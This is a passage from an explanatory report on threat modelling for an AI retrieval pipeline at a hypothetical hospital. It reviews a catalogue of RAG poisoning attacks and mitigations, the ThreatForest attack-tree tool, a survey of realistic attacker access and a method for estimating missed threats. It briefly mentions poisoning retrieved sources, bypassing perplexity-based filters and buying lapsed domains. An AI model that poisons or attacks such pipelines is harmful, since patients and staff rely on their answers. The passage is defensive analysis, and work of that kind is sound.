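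It does not always distinguish them well. If the hospital stopped collecting manufacturers' bulletins and kept only the staff pages, whose editors have to log in, the list would stay the same. This is because the filter lowers the poisoning risks only for fully internal sources and treats authenticated ones like the open web. If the hospital let the assistant order drugs, the filter would add a new attack surface but no new risk, since the 43 publications contain no attack specific to that surface. The catalogue also has no separate attack surface for indexing, so it offers little help against an administrator who edits the index directly.

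Such gaps reflect what researchers have published. Of the 43 publications, 31 (72%) concern attacks, nine (21%) defences and three general frameworks. Nouyep and colleagues cite a separate review of privacy in RAG systems that found a milder imbalance, with 56% on attacks and 36% on defences. Many of the catalogued mitigations come from the defence sections of papers about attacks, which did not test them systematically. Attackers have already bypassed some, including filters based on perplexity. The hospital would therefore have to test any of the 72 mitigations it adopted.

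The catalogue lists no mitigation for five risks, including passages that contradict each other. Yet RAGShield, a defence described earlier, should reveal at least a contradiction between two doses. So an empty entry may mean only that the catalogue's 43 publications contain no mitigation for that risk.

A rating of "fully covered" can also mislead. Nouyep and colleagues checked their catalogue against OWASP's Top 10 and counted seven of the ten categories as fully covered. One of the seven is improper output handling, which they match to three risks with no listed mitigation, so "covered" here means that the catalogue lists the problem.

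One person made all the judgements about what to extract, and practitioners have not yet tried the catalogue on a working system. Even if the catalogue covered the literature perfectly, that would not be evidence that using it reduces incidents. To test that, researchers would have to follow organisations with and without the catalogue and count the successful attacks against each.

### Attack trees written by software

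In July 2026, *THREATFOREST*, by Leo, Dykyi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business), described software that writes a threat model from a program's source code. The software, ThreatForest, uses a language model to summarise the code, propose threats, draw an attack tree for each and suggest mitigations. People can correct the summary and the list of threats before ThreatForest draws the trees.

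ThreatForest also matches each attack step to a known technique in ATT&CK, because known techniques come with advice on detection and defence. It picks the technique whose embedding is most similar to the step's, much as the hospital's retriever picks passages. In one example, it matched an insider's existing permission to read a database with a technique for running code on cloud servers.

The researchers tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications. They compared its results with those of the same language model, which had to produce the whole threat model from a single request and name the techniques from memory.

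| | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of steps matched to a suitable technique | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The quality scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for acceptable and 0.75 for good, so 0.63 is a rating between the two, not the percentage of threats that were correct. The matching score is the proportion of matches that were suitable. ThreatForest would therefore produce about 70 suitable matches per application (240 × 0.29), and the single request about 55 if it matched every step. ThreatForest would also produce about 170 unsuitable matches, compared with 32 for the single request, and someone would have to find and remove them.

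ThreatForest's main advantage is breadth. At these prices the hospital could make five single requests for less than one ThreatForest run, perhaps each about a different part of the pipeline. Leo and colleagues did not test this, so nobody knows whether the five answers would add new threats or repeat the same ones.

Language models did most of the rating too. Three models, each with different instructions, scored every item, and a fourth could confirm or lower their scores but not raise them. Human experts could review the results, but the published scores do not depend on that review. The raters agreed well, though models can share a mistake. As a check, a model from a different family scored 56 items. On the quality scales, it came within one level of the first panel's score in 97.6% of judgements, but it matched that score exactly only about half the time and tended to score higher.

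No human team analysed the seven applications for comparison, and no independent list of their real threats existed. The study therefore can't show how many threats ThreatForest missed, and missed threats were the main weakness of the STRIDE teams. Leo and colleagues estimate that ThreatForest costs far less than several meetings of engineers and security staff. That is surely true, but the saving is worthwhile only if ThreatForest finds the threats that those meetings would find.

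ThreatForest works on each threat separately, so if one stolen account makes two attacks possible, it models the theft twice and doesn't connect the two. It also estimates how likely each step is to succeed, partly from the similarity score that produced the unsuitable matches. The hospital should ignore those probabilities and use the trees as suggestions when drawing its own. Source code can show which web addresses the collector visits, but not whether the manufacturers still own them.

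### How much access attackers really have

Practitioners also dispute whether the attacks in catalogues and research papers could happen to them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) compared the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks with a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that researchers often assume attackers have access or information that is rarely available in practice. An analyst who copies such an attack into a threat model may spend the budget defending against something that no outsider could attempt.

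The attacks remain relevant despite the survey, because Grosse and colleagues also found that all six applied to some real systems. An attacker can also gain access in stages. Kumar and colleagues concede that changing or deleting training data is harder than adding to it, because the attacker first has to reach the data, but they note that a flaw in the surrounding software can provide that access. Some attacks on pipelines, such as buying a lapsed domain, need hardly any access.

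The disagreement is partly about averages, which may not describe a particular system. A survey can show that few companies let outsiders influence their training data, but the hospital retrains its classifier every night on bulletins from public websites. FRAME sensibly assesses one system and one type of attacker at a time. The hospital can do the same without the software by writing beside each attack step who could carry it out today and what access they would still need.

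### Estimating what the analysts missed

The hospital can also estimate how complete its own threat model is. Suppose two teams analyse the pipeline without talking to each other. The first finds 30 credible threats, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30 threats, or 60%. If it found 60% of all threats, the total is

24 / 0.6 = 40

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 threats, so about four are still missing.

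This estimate assumes that each team finds threats independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. Real teams tend to notice the same obvious threats and overlook the same obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Two teams working from the STRIDE chart would also share its gaps, so it would be better for one to use STRIDE and the other to start from the attacker's goals. The hospital should also compare both lists with its past incidents and penetration test results, because any problem found there but missing from both lists points to a shared blind spot.
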